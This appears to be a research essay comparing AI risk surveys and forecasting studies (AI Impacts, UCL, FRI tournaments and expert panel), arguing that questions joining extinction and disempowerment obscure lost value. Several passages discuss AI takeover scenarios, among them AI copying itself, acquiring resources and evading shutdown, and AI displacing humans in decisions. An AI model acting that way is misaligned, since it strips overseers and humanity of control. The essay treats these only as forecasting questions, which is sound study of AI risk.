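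The word "similarly" may have been meant to address this, but it is ambiguous. If it means that the disempowerment must be as bad as extinction, respondents should have excluded comfortable lives under AI rule, and the answer approximates the probability of losing nearly everything. If it means only that people lose power completely and permanently, respondents should also have counted a prosperous humanity with no say in its future. Two researchers with identical expectations could therefore give different answers, and readers could not tell why from the data.

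### A scale from extremely good to extremely bad

For the separate scale, AI Impacts asked researchers to assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and then to divide 100 percent probability among five kinds of long-run impact on humanity: extremely good, on balance good, more or less neutral, on balance bad and extremely bad. The scale comes closer to a value metric than the joined question does, since it covers every outcome and doesn't depend on whether anyone dies.

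About 68 percent of the researchers thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of this group still gave at least a 5 percent chance to an extremely bad outcome. The median probability of an extremely bad outcome was 5 percent, the same as the median for extinction or disempowerment in two of the three versions of that question. Grace and colleagues say this might mean that most of the extremely bad outcomes people had in mind were extinction or similarly severe disempowerment.

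The means fit that reading less well. Respondents gave an average of 9 percent to extremely bad outcomes but between 14 and 19 percent to extinction or disempowerment. If all such disempowerment were extremely bad, the first average should have been at least as high as the others, especially since the scale is conditional on very advanced AI existing. Some respondents may have considered disempowerment "on balance bad" or better. The format could also have lowered the 9 percent average, because people who must divide 100 percent among five categories tend to put something in each, which leaves less for the worst one. Between 2022 and 2023, the mean for extremely bad outcomes fell from 14 to 9 percent, while the mean for extinction or disempowerment rose slightly, from 15.7 to 16.2 percent.

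We can't convert the scale into an expected loss of value without deciding how much each category is worth. The example for "extremely good" was rapid growth in human flourishing, which suggests a comparison with today's world. If so, a future somewhat better than the present would be "on balance good" even if humanity missed most of what it could have achieved. At the bad end of the scale, a future of vast suffering falls in the same category as painless extinction.

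AI Impacts also asked 1,345 of the researchers how much concern eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. Seventy-three percent chose "substantial" or "extreme" concern for authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations, and 71 percent did for worsening inequality. Another scenario was AI systems with the wrong goals becoming powerful and reducing the role of humans in making decisions. People could survive all three, but the ratings combine how bad a scenario would be with how likely it is, and a value metric needs a separate estimate of each.

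Other surveys have used different outcomes. In a 2022 survey of 327 researchers in computational linguistics, which Grace and colleagues summarize, 36 percent agreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. Humanity might recover from such a war, so this bar is lower than extinction. Someone who gives such a catastrophe a 2 percent chance could also agree, because the question was only whether it is plausible.

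### An open question instead of a probability

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, criticize the AI Impacts survey for treating researchers as if their expertise gave them special access to the future, and for coming from an organization focused on existential risk. They argue that asking for the probability of a given catastrophe hides how much researchers' views vary and leaves no room for people who would describe the risks differently.

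Grace and colleagues concede that AI researchers have no known skill at forecasting and that their predictions are not a reliable guide to the truth, but argue that educated guesses are all anyone has. They also address the suspicion that worried people were more likely to take part, reporting that they kept the invitation vague, offered participants $50 and looked for signs of bias. They found no bias large enough to change the results much, although only 15 percent of the people they contacted responded.

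In the summer of 2024, O'Donovan's team at University College London surveyed more than 4,000 people who had recently written papers on AI. The survey asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and respondents answered in their own words. The team then sorted 3,718 answers by hand into 51 categories, with up to three categories per answer.

| Worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
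| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Impact on jobs | 7.1% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Concentration of power | 3.9% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Disempowerment | 1.0% |

*Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, the team's own short account from the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation, answers its title question with "Our survey suggests not". That goes too far, because the UCL and AI Impacts surveys measure different things and their results can both be right. A researcher can think that AI has a 5 percent chance of causing extinction and still worry most about misinformation, which is already here. If every researcher thought that way, AI Impacts would report a median of 5 percent and UCL would report that nobody named existential risk.

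The open question shows what comes to mind when nobody suggests an answer, and loss of human influence rarely did. The shares for alignment and control, concentration of power, existential risk and disempowerment add up to about 12 percent, and the true share is lower if some answers fell into more than one of these categories. Of the respondents who thought artificial general intelligence was inevitable, 5 percent worried about existential risk or alignment, compared with 1 percent of those who did not think so.

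Letting people answer in their own words did not separate death from disempowerment either. O'Donovan and colleagues describe their existential risk category as the fear that advanced AI could cause "catastrophic or irreversible harm", and give "Rogue AI taking over, human extinction" as an example answer. They put loss of human agency or meaning due to automation in the disempowerment category. A reply about AI systems taking control but sparing people could plausibly fit either category, or the one for alignment and control. The researchers who sorted the answers had to decide how to classify such outcomes, a decision AI Impacts had left to its respondents.

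The survey also has limits. The response rate was 7.6 percent, and more than three quarters of respondents worked at universities or research organizations. Their answers date from summer 2024, and AI systems and the public debate have changed a great deal since then.

### Safety leaders in February 2026

The Centre for Effective Altruism still used the joined question in February 2026, when it surveyed people attending its Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for leaders in existential risk. It asked for the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". Among the 59 people who agreed to share their answers, the median was 25 percent and the mean 34 percent. Answers ranged from 5 to 95 percent, and nine people gave 70 percent or more.

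This question closely resembles the AI Impacts version with a limit of 100 years, which had a median of 5 percent and a mean of 14.4 percent. The newer question's median is five times as high, and its mean is about 20 points higher. Some of the increase could reflect AI progress between late 2023 and early 2026, and the newer question doesn't require AI to be the cause. But the summit's attendees had chosen to work on existential risk, which probably explains much of the difference. The random changes of wording in the AI Impacts survey moved the mean by only about 5 points.

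The choice of outcome still matters, because all of those wordings joined extinction to disempowerment. The comments from summit attendees suggest that asking about the two separately would have made a large difference. One attendee put extinction below 10 percent but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which "may not in itself mean that the future will be bad". This person's estimate is under 10 percent on a survival metric, but on a value metric it could be higher or lower than their answer to the joined question, depending on how good life would be without power and how far the other futures fall short.

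Others changed the definition to suit their values. One didn't count a future as disempowerment if humans' considered preferences still strongly influenced it, even if humans as they exist today were gone. Another excluded futures in which people deliberately hand power to a successor species that keeps many of their values. Both attendees were judging whether what people care about would survive, which is close to a value metric. A third wondered how much control most people have over their lives even today. The median of 25 percent combines all these readings.

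The best argument for a joined question is that disempowerment and extinction may go together. One attendee thought that giving up control would probably end badly whatever the alignment method, so extinction was also quite likely. A participant in a separate online poll argued similarly that people who are powerless, worthless and in the way of those in power "just end up dead". If that is right, joining the two outcomes loses little information, because few people would live for long under AI rule. Christiano and Greenblatt disagree, because they expect AI systems to have at least a weak motive to spare many people.

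That poll asked people to pick the mildest scenario they would still call doom, on a scale that ran from a catastrophe of suffering to a world with greater welfare but much more inequality. About 80 percent of the 21 respondents did not count disempowerment as doom. The person who ran the poll did, even in the case of a bloodless takeover in which human welfare rises quickly but AI prevents people from settling space. The median probabilities were 15 percent for mass death and 15 percent for disempowerment without mass death, so including disempowerment could roughly double someone's p(doom). Only a dozen people answered the question about mass death and even fewer answered the one about disempowerment, so the poll is mainly evidence that people disagree about what "doom" covers.

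### What the safety leaders wanted to work on

The summit organizers also asked where the field should direct more or fewer resources, on a scale from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more). The strongest preference was for work to prevent people from using AI to seize power, for example to set up a permanent authoritarian state. This work scored +0.78, and 43 of the 59 respondents wanted more or much more of it. Work on "better futures", which aims to improve the future beyond preventing disaster, scored +0.51. Work to prevent a takeover by misaligned AI scored −0.14.

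Even the joined question might not cover a permanent authoritarian state. If a small group rules everyone else forever, most humans have lost their power but humanity as a whole has not, and the wording leaves unclear whether that counts as "human disempowerment". So some attendees may have left the threat they most wanted to address out of their estimates of 25 or 34 percent.

The scores were about the next unit of effort, so they don't show that attendees thought misaligned AI was the smaller danger. One attendee explained that all the issues were extremely important and that the answers reflected which were most neglected. A critic pointed out that some people may have imagined a fixed budget, where more for one area means less for another. The slight lean against work on misaligned AI came almost entirely from attendees who thought the chance of artificial general intelligence arriving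 would not reach 50% until after 2032. Those who expected it sooner leaned towards more of this work.

The same critic objected to the sample. He argued that the organizers had invited people partly because they shared certain ideas, and had then given them widely read memos urging more work on power grabs by humans before asking for their priorities. He guessed that the group represented about 30 percent of thinking about existential risk and AI safety. An organizer accepted that the event drew on a particular community but replied that attendees' votes had soon determined which memos were prominent, and that many people had probably answered before reading them. Another reader listed groups whose leading thinkers might be missing, including MIRI, the movement to pause AI and academic machine learning.

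These objections weaken the survey as evidence of what experts in general believe, but they matter less for the point about wording. If people who work on existential risk can't agree on what "disempowerment" means, a broader group of researchers probably didn't all read it the same way.

### Support for slowing down

Surveys can also avoid the problem by asking what should be done about AI instead of what will happen. More than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favored slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI (Sandle, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, November 2026). In 2023, AI Impacts asked researchers what pace of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. About 35 percent chose a slower pace and 38 percent a faster one.

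Different people answered different questions, and the 2023 list did not include the option of stopping altogether. The results therefore don't establish that many researchers changed their minds in three years, though some probably did. Support for a slowdown is also compatible with almost any view of the outcomes. One supporter might fear extinction, another a permanent loss of control in which nobody dies, and a third mass unemployment.

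## Forecasters and AI safety experts compared on extinction and on wider harm

Grace and colleagues conceded that AI researchers have no known skill at forecasting. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute put the same questions about threats to humanity to experts and to superforecasters, who have a record of high accuracy in forecasting tournaments, mostly on short-run questions about politics and economics. In 2023, the institute ran a smaller study of two groups who strongly disagreed about AI. Their estimates for extinction and collapse differed more than a hundredfold, but their estimates for a wider set of harms over the next thousand years were fairly close.

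### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022, 169 people took part in the institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which also covered nuclear war, climate change and pandemics. They made individual forecasts and then refined them in teams. The institute gave prizes for well-argued reasons. Nobody can yet check forecasts for 2050 or 2100, so for those years the institute rewarded people for correctly predicting what other participants would say.

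Both of the main outcomes counted deaths. A catastrophe meant that more than 10 percent of humanity died within five years, and extinction meant that fewer than 5,000 people were left. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, reports these medians for disasters caused by AI:

| Outcome | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
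| Catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The choice of death threshold could reverse the order of the risks. Superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were about twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe by 2100 (4 percent against 2.13 percent), but AI was about five times as likely to cause extinction (0.38 percent against 0.074 percent). To decide which threatens more value, we would need to know how well survivors would recover and who would govern them, which neither forecasting question covered.

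An AI takeover with few deaths would not count under either definition. Some teams argued that AI was unlikely to cause extinction because millions of people live in very remote places and an AI system would have little reason to make the effort to kill them. That is a good reason to assign extinction a low probability, but it has no bearing on who would be in charge afterwards. Ord had estimated a 10 percent risk of existential catastrophe from AI over roughly the next century, and Hadshar points out that his definition is strictly broader than the tournament's. The experts' 3 percent may therefore conflict with his estimate less than it seems.

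The estimates also depended on the deadline, especially the superforecasters'. In a survey after the tournament, superforecasters estimated that if artificial general intelligence arrived by 2070, the chance of extinction would be 1 percent by 2100 and 3 percent by 2200. The experts' estimates were 6 and 7 percent.

Participants who were best at predicting other people's answers gave lower estimates of risk. The median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 was 0.088 percent among the top fifth of superforecasters and 0.24 percent among the top fifth of experts. This is weak evidence that the lower estimates are right. Superforecasters scored better than experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, who are a small social group and often discuss forecasts with one another.

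The two groups' forecasts differed, but both gave AI the largest share when the institute asked how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the risks.

### Accuracy on the first questions to resolve

By mid-2025, the institute could check 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025) reports that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall. Individual members of either group did no better than a simple rule that extended current trends.

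Both groups underestimated AI progress. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, an outcome to which superforecasters had given a 2.3 percent chance and experts 8.6 percent. Across that result and three AI benchmarks, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 percent, and experts 24.6 percent. The experts were therefore less wrong about AI, even though the two groups were equally accurate across all subjects.

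We can't tell from this whose extinction forecast to trust, because the institute found no correlation between people's short-run accuracy and their views on long-run risk. Better forecasts of AI progress would mainly help predict when powerful AI will arrive, and two people who agree about that can still disagree about whether it will kill people, rule them or serve them.

### Eleven skeptics and eleven concerned participants

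The 2023 study, which Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. The organizers recruited eleven skeptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 below 1 percent in the tournament. They also recruited eleven "concerned" participants, mostly AI safety researchers, whom they expected to put the chance of existential catastrophe above 10 percent. Because the organizers chose people for their disagreement, the gap between the two groups doesn't measure how divided experts or forecasters are in general.

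Over eight weeks in April and May 2023, the participants read background material, debated on an online forum and held one-on-one video calls with members of the other group. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. By the end, each group could summarize the other's arguments well.

The main question was whether AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100. Rosenberg and colleagues defined this as either extinction or an unrecoverable collapse. A collapse had to begin before 2100 and last at least a million years, with world output below $1 trillion a year (in 2022 dollars) or a population below one million. One skeptic calculated that the output limit meant a fall of more than 99 percent, which suggested that at least 85 percent of people would be dead.

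The median skeptic's forecast rose from 0.10 percent to 0.12 percent, while the median concerned participant's fell from 25 percent to 20 percent. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, three of them because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously, a reason largely unrelated to the skeptics' arguments.

One of the six lowered their extinction forecast from 65 to 55 percent because they had come to put more weight on AI taking over without causing extinction, which they now gave a 10 percent chance. If all ten of those points came out of extinction, and life under AI rule loses 90 percent of the future's value, this person's expected value loss fell by only one point, compared with ten for their extinction forecast.

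Readers of the study disagreed about what the skeptics' resistance showed. One commenter, a superforecaster, thought that if a long argument fails to move careful people with no obvious reason to be biased, its supporters should trust it less. Others replied that the organizers had selected the skeptics for their low estimates, but he answered that the wider group in the 2022 tournament had barely moved either. This is a fair challenge to the case for extinction, but the case for a loss of human control is partly separate. One of the skeptics wrote that AI systems "could (and likely will) eventually have massive power".

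### Three gaps between the groups

Rosenberg and colleagues compared the groups on three outcomes. Their appendix also shows how much of the third forecast fell before 2100, which allows a fourth comparison.

| Outcome | Period | Skeptics | Concerned | Ratio | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction or million-year collapse | By 2100 | 0.12% | 20% | 167 | 19.9 |
| Over 60% of people die within five years | By 2100 | 1% | 32% | 32 | 31 |
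| Any of a wider cluster of harms | By 2100 | 7.6% | 35% | 4.6 | 27.4 |
| Any of a wider cluster of harms | Next 1,000 years | 30% | 40% | 1.3 | 10 |

The second outcome tests whether the groups disagreed mainly about how hard it is to kill the last few people. The skeptics' estimate for it was about eight times their estimate for existential catastrophe, so that difficulty explains some of their low numbers. But the concerned group's estimate was still 32 times the skeptics', so the groups clearly disagreed about more than that difficulty.

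The cluster consisted of three outcomes caused by AI: extinction, a fall in population to below half its 2023 level, and very low well-being. The organizers measured well-being with the World Happiness Report's average life evaluation, a score from 0 to 10 for how good people say their lives are. Well-being counted as very low if the median country scored below 4. Bolivia, the median country in 2020–2022, scored about 5.7.

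The estimates of 30 and 40 percent differ from the original 0.12 and 20 percent in both outcome and deadline, so they do not show that the groups nearly agree once the question covers more than extinction. The estimates for the cluster by 2100 isolate the effect of the wider outcome, which cut the ratio between the groups from 167 to 4.6 but increased the gap from about 20 to 27 percentage points. Extending the period to a thousand years then reduced the gap to 10 points.

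Most of the convergence between the groups came from the wider outcome when measured as a ratio, but all of it came from the longer period when measured in percentage points, which determine expected value loss. The skeptics gave the cluster a 7.6 percent chance before 2100, 12 percent in the following century and 20 percent between 2200 and 3023. The concerned group's figures were 35, 3 and 1 percent. The groups had similar totals for the millennium but expected the harm at very different times, so they could still disagree about how urgent it is to act.

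### The skeptics' greater pessimism about survivors

Deaths still make up most of the cluster in the concerned group's forecasts. The underlying survey asked about each outcome separately, and the medians for 2100 show a different pattern among futures in which most people survive.

| Outcome by 2100 | Skeptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction (sum of three medians) | Under 0.1% | 15.5% |
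| Population halved, without extinction | 1% | 5% |
| Well-being below 4, mainly from deliberate human misuse of AI | 4% | 2% |
| Well-being below 4, mainly from AI without human intent | 2.5% | 1% |
| Well-being from 4 to 8 | 25.5% | 10% |
| Well-being above 8 | 13.5% | 38% |
| Powerful AI developed but not widely used | 20.4% | 4% |
| Powerful AI not developed | 10% | 12% |

The skeptics thought very low well-being about twice as likely as the concerned group did. The concerned group had less probability left for survival of any kind, but that explains only a little of the difference. They also gave nearly three times as much probability to very high well-being as the skeptics did. The concerned group tended to expect either extinction or something close to flourishing, similar to the two groups of futures behind Bostrom's maxipok rule, while the skeptics gave more probability to the futures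 in between.

A rough calculation shows what this does to expected value. Give extinction a value of 0 and well-being above 8 a value of 1. Let the futures with a halved population or very low well-being be worth 0.2, and let all the remaining futures be worth m. With the medians scaled up to total 100 percent, the expected losses are:

| Value of a middling future (m) | Skeptics' loss | Concerned group's loss |
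|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 15% | 28% |
| 0.6 | 37% | 37% |
| 0.5 | 44% | 40% |

The groups can differ by a factor of 167 in their probability of existential catastrophe and still expect to lose the same share of value. If middling futures are worth only half as much as the best ones, the skeptics expect the greater loss. People who aren't worried about extinction may therefore still have good reason to worry about a mediocre future.

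These totals combine medians from separate questions, which don't form a single consistent forecast or describe any actual participant. For example, the concerned group's medians for the six harms in the cluster add up to 23.5 percent, but its median for the whole cluster was 35 percent. With eleven people in each group, differences of a few points mean little. The calculation does show how much the totals depend on m, which the survey didn't cover.

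The well-being score also doesn't measure who holds power. If people lived comfortably under AI rule and reported that their lives were excellent, that future would count among the survey's best outcomes, but someone who thinks that losing control of the future destroys most of its value would rank it among the worst.

### When AI becomes the main force in the world

Some participants and early readers wanted a question about AI takeover because it worried them most. Rosenberg and colleagues asked participants in what year, if ever, they would expect to agree that AI had displaced humans as the main influence on events and had at least as much power over humans as humans had over other species in 2023. The median answer was 2045 in the concerned group and 2450 among the skeptics, three of whom answered "never".

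Both groups gave about a 90 percent chance that AI would surpass people at more than 95 percent of economically relevant mental tasks by 2100. The skeptics expected AI to take centuries to get from that ability to dominance. Some thought a long tail of important tasks would still need humans, as has happened with self-driving cars. They also thought AI would be slower to gain the physical skills it needs to control resources. Others expected societies to hold powerful AI back or find it too expensive to use widely.

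The dates show that the groups expect history to go very differently, but not whether they disagree about how good it will be. Commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, Greenblatt asked whether displacement would include people following AI advisers that truly represent their interests, gradually turning themselves into AI, or carefully choosing AI successors. The institute agreed that the question was "highly imperfect". The question allowed for good outcomes in which people choose to defer to AI, and was unclear about what would happen if humans and AI merged. Some participants also said they didn't necessarily see displacement as bad.

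The concerned group's median date for displacement was 2045, which implies roughly even odds of displacement by then, but its median probability of existential catastrophe by 2100 was only 20 percent. At least 30 percentage points of the displacement probability must therefore lie in futures without extinction or collapse. Those futures could range from a welcome transfer of power to a permanent tyranny, and a value forecast would have to separate them.

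### Greenblatt's objection to the definition

Greenblatt objected mainly to the definition of existential catastrophe. He thought extinction and collapse made up only about a quarter of the existential catastrophe he expected from AI takeover. He expected that, by default, the economy would expand massively and whoever held power would keep some humans alive. He added that catastrophes without a takeover, such as a permanent totalitarian regime, probably wouldn't produce a tiny population or economy either.

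He described his views as otherwise similar to those of the concerned group. If he gave a 20 percent chance to an existential catastrophe through AI takeover, his answer to the institute's question would be about 5 percent. That would be near the bottom of the concerned group's final answers, which ranged from 2.4 to 55 percent, so a reader would take him for a moderate.

The institute replied that it had first wanted a definition closer to Ord's. But after interviewing experts, it could not find satisfactory criteria for an "unrecoverable dystopia" or for the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Its concerned advisers thought extinction and collapse would cover enough of the risk, and the institute thought the concerned group's high forecasts supported this view.

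For some participants, the definition of extinction or collapse probably covered most of the wider harm they expected. The person who ended at 55 percent, with another 10 for takeover without extinction, had 85 percent of that total inside the definition. If the same were true of the whole concerned group, its median of 20 percent would correspond to about 24 percent for the wider outcome. With Greenblatt's share of one quarter, it would correspond to 80 percent. A high answer to the narrow question therefore doesn't show how much harm people expect outside the definition.

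It is also unclear whether the output limit counts production by AI systems outside human control. The organizers excluded such production in a separate question about economic growth but published no such rule for the catastrophe question. If the exclusion applied there too, a takeover that left people alive but in control of almost nothing could count as a collapse, even if AI systems ran a booming economy. Greenblatt assumed that the AI systems' production would count as output, so he treated such a future as outside the definition.

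### Near-term questions and the value of information

The participants also looked for events by 2030 that would change their minds about 2100. Together with the organizers, they came up with about 250 ideas. They then made ten-minute forecasts on 33 of them and spent about an hour on each of four longer questions, one of which ran to 2070. They gave each event's probability and the chance of existential catastrophe if it happened, and the organizers calculated the chance if it didn't.

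Rosenberg and colleagues scored each question by its value of information, which is how much a person can expect the answer to change their forecast. Let U be existential catastrophe by 2100 and C the near-term event. When a forecast moves from p to q, the size of the change is

D(q, p) = q × log(q/p) + (1 − q) × log((1 − q)/(1 − p))

and the score is the average change over the two possible answers:

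Value of information = P(C) × D(P(U if C), P(U)) + P(not C) × D(P(U if not C), P(U))

On a logarithmic scale, a rise from 0.1 to 0.2 percent counts for far more than a rise from 15 to 15.1 percent. Without this scale, almost any change in the skeptics' forecasts would look negligible.

In one of the organizers' examples, Alice gives catastrophe a 20 percent chance and thinks there is a 35 percent chance that AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030. Her catastrophe forecast would rise to 28 percent if this happened and fall to 15.7 percent if it didn't. With base-10 logarithms, the question of whether it will happen scores 0.0045. A question that settled whether catastrophe would occur would score 0.217, so this one provides about 2 percent of the maximum possible information. The better questions for the concerned group provided a similar share.

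Among questions resolving by 2030, each group's highest-scoring question was whether people it trusted would change their minds. The concerned group's question was about five well-known AI alignment researchers, and the skeptics' was about superforecasters. The median skeptic would not have changed their forecast if the alignment researchers became less worried.

A second score, the value of discrimination, measures how much learning the answer to a question is expected to reduce the disagreement between two people. The highest-scoring question was whether METR, an organization that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find by the end of 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown in the wild. For the median pair, a skeptic at 0.2 percent and a concerned participant at 22.9 percent, the answer would be expected to close about 5 percent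 of the gap, or roughly one percentage point.

Most of that expected convergence would come from a "no", which would bring the concerned participant down to 19.4 percent and was the more likely answer under the pair's combined forecast. A "yes" would widen the gap, because it would move the skeptic only to 0.22 percent but the concerned participant to 30.5 percent.

These scores depend on people knowing how they would react to events, and there are signs that they don't. In ten-minute forecasts, the median concerned participant put the chance of existential catastrophe at 37 percent if two escalating AI disasters occurred by 2030. After about an hour's thought on nearly the same question, the median was 17 percent. Concerned participants also tended to expect that particular new policies would change their views little, but three of them lowered their forecasts during the project because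 of the political response to AI.

### Questions that predict value lost

Every score above measures information about U, which here means extinction or collapse. A question can score zero on that measure and still be very informative about value. For example, an event might have a 50 percent chance of happening and leave the chance of extinction at 5 percent either way. If it happens, the chance of permanent disempowerment is 40 percent, and if not, 10 percent. If extinction loses all of the future's value and disempowerment loses half, the expected loss is 25 percent in the first case and 10 percent in the second. Selecting questions by their value of information about extinction would exclude this one.

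The study's rankings suggest where this may have happened. The skeptics' second-best question was whether leading superforecasters would come to think it at least 90 percent likely that a technology able to cause human extinction will exist by 2100. That is an obvious question for someone who doubts that AI could kill everyone, but it reveals much less about whether people will keep any influence. The median participant in either group learned almost nothing about existential catastrophe from whether one of the top four AI labs would be in a non-democracy, though the same question could matter a great deal to someone worried about permanent authoritarian rule.

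The institute checked a small amount of data on a different outcome, the death of more than 60 percent of people, and the rankings of the questions did not seem to change much. This suggests that the rankings don't depend much on the exact death toll. It doesn't show whether they would hold for an outcome defined by lost value, since both outcomes require enormous numbers of deaths.

The question about economic growth shows how hard it would be to write a good replacement. Participants estimated the chance that world output would exceed its previous peak by at least 15 percent in a single year by 2070. The median was 43 percent in the concerned group and 2 percent among the skeptics. This was the most informative question for the concerned group, but participants disagreed about what the answer would mean. Ten of the 22 thought such growth would make existential catastrophe more likely, eight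 thought it would make it less likely, and four saw no effect.

One concerned participant would have lowered their forecast to 1 percent if the growth occurred and raised it to 19.8 percent if it didn't. This was because production by AI outside human control didn't count, so growth on this scale would show that people had learned to control very powerful systems. That would suggest a lower risk of both extinction and AI takeover, but it wouldn't show which people were in control, or whether the rest of humanity had any share in the wealth or the decisions.

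## A 2026 expert panel on deaths, democracy and life satisfaction

The 2023 study of skeptics and concerned participants included only 22 people. The Forecasting Research Institute has since recruited several hundred people for a standing panel, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. In the spring and summer of 2026, it asked them about mass death, authoritarian government, health, wealth and life satisfaction. For many questions, panelists gave one forecast for slow AI progress and another for rapid progress, so we can compare how their forecasts differ between the two scenarios on a survival metric and on several rough value metrics.

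### The panel and its scenarios

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the panel's first three surveys, which began in June 2025. In total, 339 experts completed at least one survey: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy researchers. Sixty superforecasters and 1,400 members of the US public also took part.

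Panelists receive five or six questions about once a month, with background data and resolution criteria. Experts earn $2,000 for a full year of surveys and can win prizes for accuracy and well-argued explanations. The accuracy prizes probably do little to improve forecasts about 2100.

About 28 percent of the experts who responded had ties to effective altruism, a movement that has long funded work on AI risk, compared with 14 percent of those invited. Employees of leading AI labs made up 8 percent of respondents but 18 percent of those invited. Murphy and colleagues weight the answers to correct for both imbalances and report that this hardly changes the results.

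The scenarios describe what AI can do by the end of 2030, whether or not people use it. Under slow progress, AI is a capable assistant that can handle about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day, but it rarely finds new solutions to difficult problems. Under rapid progress, it writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, finishes years of research in days or weeks, and develops new cures for cancer on its own. A moderate scenario lies in between.

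The slow scenario specifies slow progress only until 2030. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports the panel's eighth survey, in which the median expert gives an 80 percent chance that artificial general intelligence will exist before 2100 and, if it does, expects it by about 2050. A slow world could therefore have very powerful AI by mid-century, so comparing the two scenarios probably understates the total effect of such AI. Panelists may also imagine that a world with rapid progress has weaker regulation or fiercer competition, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of speed.

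### Deaths under slow and rapid progress

The ninth survey ran from May 19 to June 10, 2026. Its main question used the 2022 tournament's definition of a catastrophe, in which more than 10 percent of humanity dies within five years. The table gives the median expert's probability that AI directly causes such a catastrophe. The figures for slow and rapid progress come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), and the overall figures come from its *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026).

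| Scenario | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Overall, with no scenario assumed | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that faster AI progress raises the risk, because it leaves policy and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would lead to protective measures before a larger one killed a tenth of humanity.

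The overall figure of 5 percent by 2100 is less than half the 12 percent that AI experts gave in the 2022 tournament. The two groups were recruited differently, so the difference doesn't show that experts have become less worried.

The overall figure also depends on how likely each scenario is. In 2025, the average expert gave slow progress a 28 percent chance and rapid progress 23 percent, although critics objected that the question was really about which scenario panelists would later choose. With those weights, an overall risk of 5 percent implies a risk of about 4.4 percent under moderate progress. With the same risk estimates for each scenario, raising the weight on rapid progress to 50 percent and lowering the weight on slow progress to 10 percent would bring the overall risk to about 7 percent. There is some reason to shift the weights toward rapid progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent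 AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters had underestimated it the most and that experts had underestimated it too.

Panelists thought smaller disasters were much more likely. The median expert gave a 62 percent chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median expert also gave a one-in-four chance that such an event, if it happened, would come by 2031. Multiplying the two gives a rough probability of 16 percent by 2031.

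Defining catastrophe to include more than deaths and money can produce much higher probability estimates. In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, experts judged that 18 of 24 risks each had more than a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if organizations and governments carried on as they are. A catastrophe meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in damage, or a civilization-scale intangible harm, such as the collapse of democratic norms. Because any one of these counted, we can't tell how much of the probability involves deaths.

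### Large democracies turning authoritarian

The panel forecast political freedom separately. The Economist Intelligence Unit's Democracy Index currently classifies two of the world's ten largest economies, China and Russia, as authoritarian. With no scenario assumed, the median expert expects about the same number in 2040. Under rapid AI progress, the median expert gives a roughly 25 percent chance that the total reaches four or more, which the Forecasting Research Institute describes as two of today's eight largest democracies turning authoritarian. The chance of five or more is 5 percent. Panelists with higher forecasts argued that rapid progress strengthens surveillance, censorship and repression.

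The 25 percent probably comes from the question format. When the panel forecasts a quantity, panelists usually name the value they associate with a fixed probability, such as the number of countries they see a one-in-four chance of reaching. If that was the format here, they chose the four countries but not the 25 percent, so it shouldn't be compared with the catastrophe figures as if they had chosen both freely. Still, the forecast implies that under rapid progress the median expert thinks this political change by 2040 is several times as likely as an AI catastrophe by 2050.

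If a democracy turns authoritarian and nobody dies, a survival metric doesn't register the change. On a value metric, the loss depends on which countries turn authoritarian and for how long. India has more people than the other seven democracies combined but counts as only one country. Over thousands of years, a dictatorship that falls in 2060 might destroy little value, while one that AI makes permanent could destroy nearly all of it. Both would have the same classification in 2040. The count could also miss a country that keeps its elections while AI systems make most of the important decisions.

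### Longer lives and faster growth

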